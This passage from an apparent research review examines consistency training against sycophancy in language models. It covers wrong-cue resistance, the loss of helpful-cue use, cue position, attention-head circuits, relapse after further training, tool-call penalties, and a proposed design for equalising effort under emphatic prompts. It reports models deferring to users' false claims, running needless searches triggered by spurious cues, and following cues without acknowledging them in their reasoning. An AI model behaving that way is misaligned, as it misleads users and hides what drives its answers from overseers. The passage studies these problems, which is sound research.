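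The objectives make this outcome likely. Write *x′ₖ* for the clean prompt *x* with a cue for option *k*. The BCT loss is lowest, on average over sampled targets, when

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x'_k) = \pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid x) \quad\text{for every answer } a \text{ and every } k.$$

The right-hand side does not contain *k*, so when the loss is at its minimum, the model's answer cannot depend on which option the cue names, or therefore on whether the cue is right. ACT and AttCT apply the same condition to internal states, and their losses reach zero only when the cue does not change those states at the tokens they compare. Ignoring the cue also equalises the two rates that RMCT compares.

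Including correct cues in the training data does not solve this problem, because the BCT target is still the model's answer to the clean prompt. The target contradicted the correct cue in 144 of the 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama. In those cases, BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion and repeat its own mistake.

The suggestions in the training data were also right only 20% of the time, no better than random guesses among four or five options, so a model could reasonably learn from this data to give suggestions no weight. People who suggest an answer are presumably right more often than that, and the loss appears when the model ignores their suggestions too.

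Trained models could therefore be expected to follow helpful cues less often, but the size of the drop could not be predicted, because training stops before the training loss reaches its minimum and a method could have reduced the influence of wrong cues on familiar questions first.

### Small models, and a check on larger ones

Both models are small and date from 2024. They were trained with one kind of cue in one position and had no chance to reason, whereas the original BCT and RMCT experiments used chains of thought. Reasoning could matter a lot. A companion paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), reports that wrong cues overturned 84% of Tulu 3 8B's correct answers to arithmetic questions when the model answered immediately, but 10% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, where the model cannot recompute the answer, the rate fell only from 92% to 64%.

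The ranking of the methods is less certain than the pattern they share, because the methods differed in batch size, number of updates and which weights they trained. When Gupta and colleagues ran RMCT in its original setting, the trained cue switched the model's answer on about 36% of questions, compared with about 14% in the logs released by RMCT's developers. Learning rates were also chosen for resistance to wrong cues, with no credit for using correct ones. However, the shared pattern held at neighbouring learning rates, so this choice alone does not explain it.

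The predictions give some protection against choosing favourable results afterwards. Gupta and colleagues scored 27 outcomes, of which 14 matched the prediction. Several passed or failed within the margin of error, and one passed because a rate fell by 0.05 percentage points. The prediction that every method would lower helpful-cue following with every seed held on both models and was among the better supported. Gupta and colleagues made no predictions about the ratios or the same-question test, so those analyses were exploratory.

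An experiment on larger reasoning models was consistent with the main result. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In most of their training prompts, a system prompt told the model to please the user, and the user stated a false belief. One of their methods trained the model to respond as it had without this pressure, so its targets were equivalent to those of BCT. After this training, QwQ's rate of agreement with users who suggested the *correct* answer fell from 91.5% to 76.3%, and the DeepSeek model's rate fell from 88.9% to 50.0%.

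Training also made the models worse at following instructions. QwQ complied with 94.2% of harmless system-prompt requirements before training and 74.8% afterwards, and the DeepSeek model's compliance fell from 82.4% to 54.8%. QwQ's compliance with "never use commas" fell from 100% to 20%. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, so ordinary capability tests would have missed the problem, which Tang and Khanna call *context blindness*. The training pressure came from the system prompt, which probably encouraged the models to ignore other things written there. BCT with suggestions in the user's message might reduce compliance with system-prompt instructions less.

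They then changed the targets so that the reasoning first acknowledged the pressure and declined to follow it, and added training on harmless system prompts. This restored compliance to 93.6% on QwQ and 81.4% on the DeepSeek model, but left agreement with correct users at 77.0% and 52.8%. Most of that lost agreement was on questions the models could not answer alone, where, as Tang and Khanna point out, the models cannot distinguish a correct suggestion from a false one. Following instructions and accepting useful suggestions are evidently separate abilities, so repairing one need not restore the other.

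### The position of the cue

Gupta and colleagues tested the suggestion in four positions: before the question, between the question and the answer options, just after the options, and at the end of the prompt. Training had used only the first. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced harmful-cue following at each position. A negative number means wrong cues became more influential.

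| Model | Method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
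| Llama 3.1 8B | AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

ACT and AttCT had almost no effect on how models responded to cues placed after the options. Testing only the cue position used in training would have made both methods look like near-complete solutions.

Late cues were also stronger to begin with. The untrained Gemma followed a wrong cue on 49.3% of questions when the cue came first and 87.8% when it came last. To rule out strength as the explanation, Gupta and colleagues compared early and late cues that the untrained model had followed at similar rates. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and only 17% when it came after them. Wording mattered much less than position, as new phrasings before the options lost about as much influence as phrasings like those in training.

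RMCT on Llama is the clearest exception, with a gap of 23 points between cues before the question and cues just after the options. RMCT on Gemma looks robust largely because the trained model prefers to answer D. When Gupta and colleagues counted every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the favoured letter, its reduction in cue-following for cues after the options fell from 54% to 18%. On the same count, the reduction was 36% for BCT and still 63% for RMCT on Llama.

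In *position-diverse BCT*, each training cue appeared at one of the four positions, chosen at random. For cues at the end of the prompt, this reduced harmful-cue following by 93% on Gemma, compared with 18% after ordinary BCT, and by 55% on Llama, where ordinary BCT had increased it by 21%. However, the reduction on Llama for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%, and accuracy on clean prompts on Gemma was 36.9%, compared with 40.6% after ordinary BCT and 45.4% before training. The models also did not learn to tell helpful cues from harmful ones. With late cues covered, helpful-cue following on Gemma fell by 66.8 points and harmful-cue following by 53.4.

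Chua and colleagues varied the cue's position in their original recipe, so the weakness at late positions comes partly from the decision to put every cue first. Training pairs for emphasis would need to vary the position too.

Another variant also extended the effect, without varying the cue's position in training. It left the prompt out of the loss, dropped the general instruction data and used a learning rate ten times higher. On Gemma, it removed 85% of harmful-cue following when the cue came at the end of the prompt, even though every training cue came first. Several settings changed at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The variant's ratio was 1.15, so it was no more selective than the rest.

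### The heads that carry a cue

Consistency training could make a model resist cues by either removing or weakening the mechanism that makes it follow them. A stronger or unfamiliar cue might still trigger a weakened mechanism.

Each layer's attention is divided among several *heads*, which each draw on earlier tokens in a different pattern. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues searched for the heads that carry a cue to the answer. They applied activation patching to one head at a time, at the last token of wrapped prompts that had changed a model's answer. If this restored the correct answer, the head had probably helped to carry the cue. Patching the eight best heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, across four kinds of cue. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

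Some of these, the *reader* heads, attend mainly to the letter of the cued option. Others, the *writer* heads, attend mostly elsewhere but strongly affect the answer. The paper calls the two groups together a circuit. This circuit already exists in models that have only learned to predict text, and about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues were enough to make such a model follow cues in a chat. So models can follow cues without training that rewards agreement with users.

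Gupta and colleagues tested whether this circuit still contributed to errors after consistency training. In cases where cues still caused errors, they replaced the outputs of the circuit heads with their clean values. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the method and model, compared with 82% for Gemma and 65% for Llama before consistency training. Replacing the outputs of random heads corrected at most 12%. These results suggest that training did not remove the circuit, since the replacement would otherwise have corrected few errors.

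This result favours damping, but most of the remaining errors came from held-out cues, which training had weakened least. After RMCT on Llama, only 5 of the 198 errors came from the trained cue. An error is also, by definition, a case where the cue still influenced the answer, so this test provides little evidence about how training blocked cues in the other cases.

In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues copied the attention weights from one block of layers in the trained model into the untrained one and measured how much of the resistance to cues transferred. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the effect, while copying the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. Both methods therefore seem to act mainly on what reaches the circuit. BCT looked similar on Gemma, but on Llama the late layers reproduced a quarter of its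 effect. The team could not test RMCT this way because it also changed weights outside attention.

Earlier comparisons found that BCT and the internal methods learn different solutions. Those findings need not conflict with these results, because the earlier evidence came from loss curves and average activation changes, which do not measure the circuit. Methods can change a model in different ways while the model still uses the same heads.

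If right and wrong suggestions act through the same attention heads, damping those heads will weaken the effects of both. *Many Biases, One Circuit* tests this by cutting Gemma's attention to the cue by 90%, without any training. This removed 75% of the errors that wrong cues had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. In a smaller test on Llama, the two figures were further apart, at 85% and 60%.

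Other ways of reducing sycophancy face a similar problem, even when the useful information comes with evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four small models to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back. With Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, this reduced unjustified changes of answer by 32.9 points, but it also made the model 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given a note with the evidence. Training for both goals at once improved both in 9 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, so the conflict is common but can be avoided.

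The pattern extends to current models, at least for prompts that warn against sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how often models adopted an answer from a user and from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. When a system prompt warned four frontier models about deferring to users, they adopted fewer answers from both users and the trustworthy source, although the warning mentioned only users. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87, but this covers only a few models and prompts, and it leaves open whether training could separate the two habits.

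### Two attempts to make BCT selective

Since ordinary BCT targets take no account of whether the cue is right, Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of target that do. *Bayes-BCT* treats the suggestion as evidence from a source that is right with probability *r*. It starts with the untrained model's probability for each answer *a* on the clean prompt and adjusts it towards the cued option *k*:

$$p(a \mid x, k) \propto \pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid x) \times \begin{cases} r & \text{if } a = k \\ (1-r)/(K-1) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

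where *K* is the number of options. The training target is a sample from this distribution. With four options and *r* = 0.8, an option that the model would choose 25% of the time becomes the target 80% of the time when the user suggests it. An option that the model would choose only 3% of the time becomes the target 27% of the time. The targets thus defer to the user when the model is unsure and mostly resist when it is confident.

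*Gold-gated BCT* instead uses the correct answer to the question. It keeps a target that is right and corrects a wrong target if the cue names the correct option. It drops examples where the target and the cue are both wrong.

| Model | Targets | Helpful drop | Harmful drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BCT | 38.4 | 30.4 | 1.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bayes-BCT, *r* = 0.8 | 27.6 | 19.1 | 1.45 |
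| Gemma 2 2B | Gold-gated BCT | 24.3 | 22.9 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BCT | 14.6 | 4.1 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bayes-BCT, *r* = 0.8 | 3.6 | −5.2 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gold-gated BCT | 9.4 | 1.9 | 5.06 |

Both variants preserved more helpful-cue following than BCT, but only because they reduced cue following less overall. On Llama, Bayes-BCT even increased the influence of wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that on Gemma, each variant would achieve at least half of BCT's reduction in following wrong cues, with at most half of its reduction in following helpful ones. Both variants reduced wrong-cue following enough, but they also reduced helpful-cue following by more than half as much as BCT did.

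The gold-gated result likely arose because the person who builds the data can see the correct answer, but the model can't. The model can only learn to defer when it is unsure, which is harder than learning to give all suggestions a little more weight. Dropping examples must also have raised the share of correct cues, from a fifth in the full data to about a third, so a model could reduce its loss by trusting every user slightly more.

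Imitating fixed targets may also be a poor way to teach this distinction. According to *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), a model learned when to accept a claim from preference optimisation on examples that stated how reliable the source was, but not from imitation. Gupta and colleagues tried only these two designs, on one set of 1,213 questions and at the learning rate they had chosen for ordinary BCT, so other targets or more data might work better.

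### Relapse after further training

Developers often continue to train a model, so resistance to cues has to survive unrelated updates. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on ordinary instruction data and measured harmful-cue following again. These are the percentages for the trained cue:

| Model | When | Untrained | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Before | 49.0 | 11.6 | 24.1 | 25.7 | 9.1 |
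| Gemma 2 2B | After | 58.9 | 18.5 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 55.5 | 35.0 | 23.6 | 27.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After | 69.9 | 49.2 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 19.2 |

("Untrained" here means without consistency training.)

The planned measure was the share of each method's improvement that later training undid. For example, ACT had reduced harmful-cue following on Gemma by 24.9 points, and later training undid 8.9 of those points, or about 36%. Across the methods, the share undone ranged from 19% to 45% on Gemma and from 29% to 67% on Llama.

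But the same fine-tuning also made models without consistency training more susceptible, by 9.9 points on Gemma and 14.4 on Llama. After subtracting that increase, there was no clear relapse on Gemma. The largest remaining loss on Llama was 16%, for ACT, and its interval included zero. RMCT's rate on Llama rose by 15 points, which is close to the rise without consistency training, but it started very low and more than quadrupled, so the comparison depends on whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio.

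Tang and Khanna found less relapse after harmless training and far more after hostile training. After 100 steps on the model's own honest answers, their models affirmed a user's false claim about as often as they had just after the BCT-like training, at 2.2% for QwQ and 5.8% for the DeepSeek model. Those answers were closer to the models' existing behaviour than instruction data written by other models, which may explain why they disturbed it less. Ten steps on deceptive examples then raised the rates to 65.2% and 82.5%, compared with 71.1% and 63.1% before any training. The same number of examples taught the untrained models to give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had previously resisted. The trained models therefore returned to the old behaviour more readily than the untrained models learned it on new questions, as one would expect if training had left the underlying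 mechanism in place.

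## Rewarding models for using a cue only when it helps

Consistency training gives a model no incentive to keep responding to useful cues, and adding labels to BCT's targets did not make it selective. Another approach is to supervise the decision to act on a cue, usually by rewarding the model when acting on it helps and penalising it when it doesn't. Yang and colleagues studied the closest published analogue of an emphasis-effort shortcut. In their experiments, a superficial feature of the prompt made an agent run a web search that the task didn't need.

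### A tag that triggers web searches

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. The model could use either tool on any question, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In each training run, one cue appeared on all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cues were a tag resembling a web index entry, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. The content of these cues has no bearing on whether a question needs a search.

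Yang and colleagues then gave the trained agents maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows the agents' search rates, in percent, on DeepMath, which supplied the training problems, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Web index tag | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
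| Reference tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

An agent trained on the same questions without any cues searched at most 1.8 points more often when a cue appeared, so the habit came from training.

Accuracy did not reliably reflect the size of the problem. With the web index tag, the agent's search rate on GSM8K was 40.1%, yet its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the tag. With the answer tags, it searched much less, but its accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 81.6%.

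The shortcut formed for search but not for Python. When code-related cues appeared on the maths problems during training, the agent did not start running much more Python on factual questions. Accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths had stayed at 45 to 50%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent associates a cue with a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. They did not test a code-related cue on an agent that had learned the maths task, so their explanation relies on comparing two different tools. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

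If both conditions apply to effort, emphasis would probably lead to a shortcut. Current models already reason effectively at length, and "this is important" suggests care just as a web index tag suggests a search.

### How often the cue and the task must coincide

In the main runs, every prompt with the cue was a search task. Yang and colleagues also tried lower shares of search tasks among these prompts, using the answer tags as the cue. The table gives the increase in the search rate on maths problems when the cue is present, in percentage points.

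| Training prompts with the cue that were search tasks | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect is strong at 80% and above and mostly disappears at 70% and below. The 2.1 points at 50% are probably noise, because the cue carries no information about the task there. If the threshold for effort is similar, a model would learn the shortcut of working longer on emphatic prompts only if long work was rewarded on about four in five of those prompts in training. A large and varied training set might not contain such a strong association.

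But the exact threshold would probably differ elsewhere, because it comes from one cue, one 7-billion-parameter model and one run of 30 training steps at each level. Longer training could turn a weaker association into a habit, or give the agent time to learn which questions need a search.

### A penalty for unnecessary tool calls

To make needless searches costly, Yang and colleagues added a penalty:

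$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary tool calls}).$$

A correct answer with one needless search earns 0.5. A correct answer with two needless searches earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. GPT-5 Nano judged whether each call was necessary from the question, the tool type and the tool's input. Its instructions defined a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool.

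With this tool-necessity reward, the search rate on maths problems was at most 0.3%, even when the cue was present. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with a cue rose from 81.6–86.4% to about 92%. On DeepMath problems with a cue, accuracy was within 4 points of that of an agent trained without cues, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Removing the shortcut therefore did not clearly reduce accuracy on these tasks.

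But these tests covered only maths problems, where every search is needless, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have the same low search rate. The task reward should prevent this, because searches help with factual questions. Yang and colleagues do not report how the agents with the necessity reward did on those questions, so their result shows that the reward can remove needless searches but not whether it preserves useful ones.

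The judge's instructions also list double-checking as an unnecessary use of a tool. That makes sense when the aim is to stop agents from searching the web during arithmetic. It would be wrong for a dosage calculation where the user has written "check every step", so a similar judge for effort would have to account for the user's instructions and the stakes.

### Cues that are right half the time

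Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, try to remove the model's reason for using a cue in the first place. They turned MMLU-Pro questions into choices between two options and added a claim about what most people believe, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim was right for half of the questions and wrong for the other half, so it gave no information about the answer. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning and these rewards:

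| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The claim is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |

A response in the required format earns another 0.1. A correct answer earns no bonus when the claim is also right, because a bonus for agreement could teach the model to follow the majority.

The next table gives Qwen3-4B's percent accuracy on test questions. Training used only claims about a majority or a general consensus, but at least one template referred to general agreement among experts, so the expert claims in the test were not entirely new.

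| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0 | 84.4 |
| Majority claim, right | 83.8 | 91.9 |
| Majority claim, wrong | 70.1 | 83.3 |
| Expert claim, right | 82.5 | 87.9 |
| Expert claim, wrong | 73.1 | 75.6 |

Training raised accuracy by 8.1 points with a correct majority claim and by 7.4 points without a cue, so most of the gain with the claim was general improvement on the task. Compared with prompts without a cue, a correct claim raised accuracy by 6.8 points before training and 7.5 points afterwards, while a wrong claim lowered it by 6.9 points before training and 1.1 points afterwards. By this more informative measure, the trained model used the claim selectively. With only 432 test questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so the difference between correct and wrong claims is suggestive but not precise.

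A correct claim still helps a model trained on uninformative claims, possibly because it makes the model look at an option again and judge from its own reasoning whether that option is correct. Wang and colleagues examined 50 reasoning traces from each model, and the results fit this explanation. The share with explicit verification rose from 45% to 91%, and the share in which the model acknowledged a conflicting cue and gave a reason for overriding it rose from 8% to 78%. BCT, by contrast, tends to make models mention cues less often.

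After supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, by contrast, 89% of the sampled traces included a claim of independence from outside opinion, but only 12% included any verification.

Balancing right and wrong claims explains only part of the result. Before training, Qwen3-4B kept its answer on 63.6% of questions when a wrong majority claim appeared. The full method raised this to 80.0%. Training without the extra rewards and penalties that depend on the claim raised it to only 65.8%, even though the claims were still right half the time.

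Those extra terms also favour disagreement. A model with no idea of the answer would earn 0.60 on average by always opposing the claim and 0.25 by always following it. With these rewards, choosing the option that the claim supports pays only when the model gives it a probability above about 61%. (The division by the standard deviation in standard GRPO would largely remove this preference, but the update rule that Wang and colleagues print does not include that step.)

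Training on both right and wrong claims was still important. A model trained only on wrong claims kept its answer on 84.2% of questions with a wrong claim, slightly more than one trained with the balanced method. But when the claim was right, it kept its answer on only 71.2% of questions, down from 90.4% before training. The balanced method left this figure almost unchanged, at 89.7%. Training only on wrong cues can therefore teach a model to reject whatever a cue supports, which was a possible flaw in several of the consistency training experiments.

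### Training a model to resist and accept persuasion

A model loses nothing by ignoring a wrong majority claim, but another person's argument may contain a correction that the model needs. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both kinds of case. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several responses at each turn, which produced a tree of possible conversations.

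Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave each response a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the responses that followed from it. A response that only disagreed could therefore score well if it led to a correct answer later. The researchers then paired alternative responses that had different scores, balanced the cases of resistance and acceptance, and trained on the preferred responses, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

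The test was also balanced. In half of the conversations the model started with a correct answer and met an argument for a wrong one, and in the other half the roles were reversed. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

| Training | Should resist | Should accept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
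| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training only for resistance left the model almost unable to accept corrections. It also didn't improve average resistance on this model, partly because results varied a lot between runs and some runs produced models that refused to answer. Resistance improved on the two smaller models in the study, but acceptance still fell to about 20%. Balanced training gave the best overall accuracy on all three models.

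Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the probabilities the 8-billion-parameter version gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. Adding how confident each speaker sounded, or whether the new answer was correct, hardly improved the prediction. The model had learned to defer when the proposed answer seemed more plausible than its own. Gupta and colleagues did not find this simple form of selectivity in any of the four consistency methods.

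Balanced training doesn't always work this well, and in the experiments by Ma and colleagues its results differed between models. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure made it much less likely to use evidence on a fact-checking dataset. Training it for both goals prevented this decline: unjustified changes of answer fell by 26.4 points, and corrections based on evidence rose by 0.9. But with Qwen3-8B, training for both goals succeeded on only one of four datasets. That model rarely changed its answers under pressure before training, and training often made it do so more.

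Conversely, training Llama 3.1 8B only to use evidence on a set of numerical problems raised justified corrections by 15.0 points but also raised unjustified changes by 11.7 points. Ma and colleagues found that the attention heads and neurons behind the two behaviours overlap substantially, which may explain why changing one often affects the other. On one set of factual questions, however, suppressing unjustified changes reduced them by 41.9 points in the same model and also increased its corrections when it was given evidence.

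The conflict may also depend on how much a model can reason. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model cannot finish reasoning, but not when it has enough room to finish. Tests that allow only a short answer might therefore overstate how much training for resistance reduces self-correction.

### Preferences or imitation

*Resist, Update, Reject* compares preference optimisation with imitation on a task where the correct decision follows from a simple rule. The model has already chosen one of two answers, with probability *p* of being right. A source then supports the other answer and states its own reliability, *r*. Assuming that the source's evidence is independent, the odds that its answer is right are

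$$\frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

These odds exceed 1 exactly when *r* is larger than *p*, so the model should switch only then. For example, if a source is right 75% of the time, the model should switch when its confidence in its own answer is 70%, but not when it is 80%.

Training examples that ignore reliability cannot teach this rule. When the examples rewarded resisting pressure and accepting testimony, no weighting of the two taught the model to do well at both following reliable sources and rejecting sources no better than chance. Increasing the weight on acceptance raised the rate of following reliable sources from 0% to 97%, but lowered the rate of rejecting sources no better than chance from 85% to 0%.

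The next experiment covered many combinations of *r* and *p* and labelled each with the correct decision. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decided correctly in 64% of cases, or 72% when the prompt stated the rule. DPO raised accuracy to 84%, and IPO, a related preference method, raised it to 86%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered accuracy to 50%.

A preference pair shows the model both the right decision and the wrong one, which may make the difference easier to learn. But the imitation run used the same settings as the preference runs, which may not have suited it, so this one comparison doesn't show that imitation can't teach the rule.

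The trained model also relied too much on what sources said about themselves. When an independent audit contradicted a source's stated reliability, the model followed the audit in only 25% of cases, down from 46% before training. Training on stated evidence generally has this weakness. If a model learns to work harder when a prompt mentions a patient, for example, anyone could exploit it by mentioning one.

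### When a later reward favours the cue

Developers often apply reinforcement learning after other kinds of fine-tuning, so a model that has learned to ignore a cue may later be rewarded for following it. Turpin and colleagues created an extreme case of this by using a faulty grader after BCT. Ninety percent of the prompts contained a cue for a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded only that answer. The remaining prompts had no cue, and the grader rewarded the correct answer.

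The reward training undid the earlier invariance, even for the two cues used in BCT. Their influence had fallen from 30% of answers to 2%, but rose to at least 99% after the reward training.

This is not surprising, because following the cue was the best strategy under the new reward. After BCT the model answered 71% of questions correctly without a cue, so it would still have picked any particular wrong option about 10% of the time by chance. Those choices earned the reward, so reinforcement learning could make them more common.

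The BCT model also hardly ever acknowledged following the cues, while the model first trained to acknowledge them usually did. That training used reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 had edited to mention the cue's influence.

In this experiment the cue predicted the reward perfectly, but in ordinary training emphasis would probably be linked to reward much more weakly. Models had also relapsed little when Tang and Khanna tried more harmless kinds of later training. But a developer who plans further reinforcement learning should not assume that the effects of earlier consistency training will last.

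### Keeping invariance in the reward

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen et al., 2026) addresses this problem by making invariance part of the reward training. Its prompts come in pairs that differ only in a person's race or gender. The paper labels a pair *invariant* if both prompts should get the same response, *dependent* if the response needs to take the difference into account, and *agnostic* if either is acceptable.

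For invariant pairs, one of their methods adds a penalty to the usual reward for helpfulness:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2,$$

where μ and μ′ are the average scores that a reward model gives to responses to the two prompts. This is the same form as RMCT's objective, with a quality score in place of the frequency of a behaviour. Neither prompt has to be the clean one, and the responses can differ in wording if their average quality is the same.

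A reward model can score the same response differently under different prompts. If it gave every response to one prompt 2 extra points, the penalty would treat identical responses as unequal and push the language model to make them different. Demir and colleagues therefore score both sets of responses under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she" where needed. This could also help with emphasis. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores when the prompt is emphatic, scoring both sets of answers under the plain prompt would remove that effect from the comparison.

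They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 1,000 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made responses more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. All the methods they tried slowed this increase, but none prevented it. According to three judge models, the version that scores responses under the same prompt produced the best open-ended answers. It also kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

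Another version compared the model's next-token probabilities on the two prompts. It did well on forced-choice benchmarks but much worse on open-ended answers, which started out similar and then diverged despite the local token matching.

Demir and colleagues trained on a mixture of invariant and dependent pairs and applied the penalty only to the invariant ones. Responses to the dependent pairs kept their quality. This method builds selectivity directly into invariance training, but the pairs must be labelled correctly. The penalty also wouldn't control effort by itself, because responses of 200 and 2,000 tokens can receive the same score.

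### What the trainer has to supply

Ordinary consistency training needs only related prompts and an acceptable reference behaviour. The alternatives need more information, and the evidence that they preserve useful responses varies.

| Method | What it needs | Evidence that useful responses survive |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-necessity reward | Correct answers and a judge for each tool call | Not reported for tasks that need the tool |
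| Non-predictive cues | Correct answers and cues that are right half the time | Right claims still raised accuracy |
| Balanced persuasion training | Correct answers and examples of both good and bad persuasion | Better acceptance of corrections on the two Llama models, slightly worse on Mistral 7B |
| Preference training with stated reliability | The source's reliability and the model's confidence for each example | More correct decisions about when to switch |
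| Counterfactual invariance training | A reward model and labels for which pairs should match | Dependent pairs kept their quality |

Correct answers are easy to obtain for trivia or arithmetic, but they do not show how much work a question needs. A trainer could estimate this by sampling many short and long attempts at the same question. If the long attempts succeed no more often, the extra work is unnecessary, which is the second condition in the definition of a spurious tool call that Yang and colleagues use. Small benefits would be hard to detect this way, because distinguishing a success rate of 90% from one of 95% takes several hundred attempts of each length. A trainer could pool similar questions to reach that number.

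Essays, advice and other open-ended work often have no correct answer, so the trainer would have to rely on a judge. A judge that rewards length or thoroughness for its own sake could reintroduce the behavior that the training is meant to remove.

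## Applying consistency training to emphasis and effort

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to put equal effort into prompts with and without emphasis. The design here is a proposal based on experiments with other cues. Its token counts are invented, except those attributed to a named study.

### Four versions of each question

The training data should contain each question in four versions:

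| | Calm | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|
| No effort instruction | *Plain*: the question alone | *Emphasis*: the question, then "THIS IS EXTREMELY IMPORTANT!!!" |
| Effort instruction | *Instruction*: the question, then "Check every step" | *Both*: the question with both additions |

The model should put as much effort into each emphatic version as into its calm counterpart, and the instruction should keep the effect it had before training.

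The prefixes that Kumar and Dobariya tested show why a trainer needs all four. Their polite prefix includes an instruction to evaluate the question "carefully", and their very polite prefix doesn't. On Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the polite prefix led to the longest responses of the seven prefixes, averaging 2,195 tokens, compared with 1,979 for the very polite prefix. On GPT-4o, the polite prefix led to shorter responses than the very polite one, averaging 277 tokens compared with 286. These figures don't isolate the effect of "carefully", because no prefix has the same tone without that word.

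### A worked example in tokens

Suppose a model produces these average response lengths before training and after two possible kinds of training:

| Model | Plain | Emphasis | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 600 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Blanket suppression | 400 | 420 | 500 | 510 |
| Selective suppression | 400 | 420 | 880 | 900 |

In the original model, emphasis adds 200 tokens compared with the plain question, and the instruction adds 500. After either kind of training, emphasis adds 20 tokens, a reduction of 90%. The instruction adds 100 tokens after blanket suppression, a loss of 80%, and 480 after selective suppression, a loss of 4%.

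A trainer who uses only the plain and emphatic questions can't tell these outcomes apart, because both models produce 400 and 420 tokens on them. Training on those pairs alone therefore permits the blanket solution. An objective that covers all four versions penalises it:

$$\mathcal{L} = (m_E - m_P^0)^2 + (m_B - m_I^0)^2 + (m_P - m_P^0)^2 + (m_I - m_I^0)^2.$$

Here *m* is the trained model's average length on the plain (*P*), emphasis (*E*), instruction (*I*) or combined (*B*) version, and the superscript 0 marks the original model's average.

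| Term | Blanket | Selective |
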